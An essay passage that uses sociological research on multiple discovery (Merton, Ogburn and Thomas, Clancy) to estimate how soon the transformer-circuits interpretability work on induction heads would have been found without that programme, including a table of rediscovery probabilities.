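Sociologists have studied the idea that discoveries will happen anyway. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Robert Merton went further in 1961. He held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other scientists found them again.

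Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He notes that this theory fits its own history, since people had repeatedly rediscovered it over centuries.

Academic researchers clearly had the means to develop the circuits view, because the algebra was public and two-layer models are small enough for a university laboratory to train. They had only some of the motivation they needed. After GPT-3, many people wanted to know how a model can learn from its prompt, and induction heads are a partial answer. But few had a reason to study transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, which predict text poorly and have no practical use.

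Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show only that multiple discovery is possible, because they leave out discoveries made once. Clancy therefore looked for studies that count both single and multiple discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said that someone had already published the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of this happening over a whole project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where a public database records nearly every finished protein model, two or more teams had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins.

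One can turn such rates into a rough estimate of how long a missed discovery would take. If someone else has a chance $p$ of making it in any given year, the chance that it happens within $n$ years is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

| Chance per year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, about the measured rate | 6% | 14% | 46% |
| 10%, Clancy's example for important ideas | 19% | 41% | 88% |
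| 30%, a much more optimistic assumption | 51% | 83% | 99.9% |

None of the measured rates comes from machine learning, where many people were working on the same architecture, so 3% is probably too low here. The formula also uses the same chance for every year, although the chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates. But expecting a delay of two years or less requires a rate about ten times the measured one.

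Important discoveries do have more people looking for them. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. Proteins that several teams worked on also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17. But the extra effort goes to problems that look important beforehand. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those that only turn out to be important afterwards.

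By this standard, the sum over heads and the output-value map would have appeared without the circuits programme, since several groups needed them for other reasons. Someone would probably have found a mechanism for learning from prompts within a few years, because many people were interested in the question. The decision to explain a complete toy model from its weights was the least likely to be made elsewhere, since it looked important only after it had led to the discovery of induction heads.

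Research communities that are separated tend to move towards different topics, and don't necessarily make the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which scientists had little access to work from enemy countries. Judging by the titles of their papers, the topics on the two sides became less similar every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also worked on different problems. After it ended, a Harvard mathematician asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had been unsolved for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such questions. Academics and the circuits researchers were never that isolated from each other, but without the programme, academics might have continued in their own direction.

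Even Merton thought individuals affect the timing of discoveries. In his 1961 paper, he described a scientific genius as equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists". Several people in the circuits programme worked on the framework for about a year, and they had software for inspecting models of any size and an internal website for browsing the models' neurons. Other researchers could have done the same work, but probably more slowly.

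If the framework paper had appeared two years later, researchers would have had to do much of the follow-up work later or without the framework. Just over a year after the paper came out, Elhage and colleagues' list of this work already included several reproductions of induction heads, a circuit of attention heads for a specific language task, and a detailed theory of superposition.

The programme also brought people into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community around it for the new popularity of interpretability research, and mention millions in grants from charities linked to effective altruism. If an academic had described induction heads in 2023 instead, far fewer researchers might have been ready to build on the discovery.
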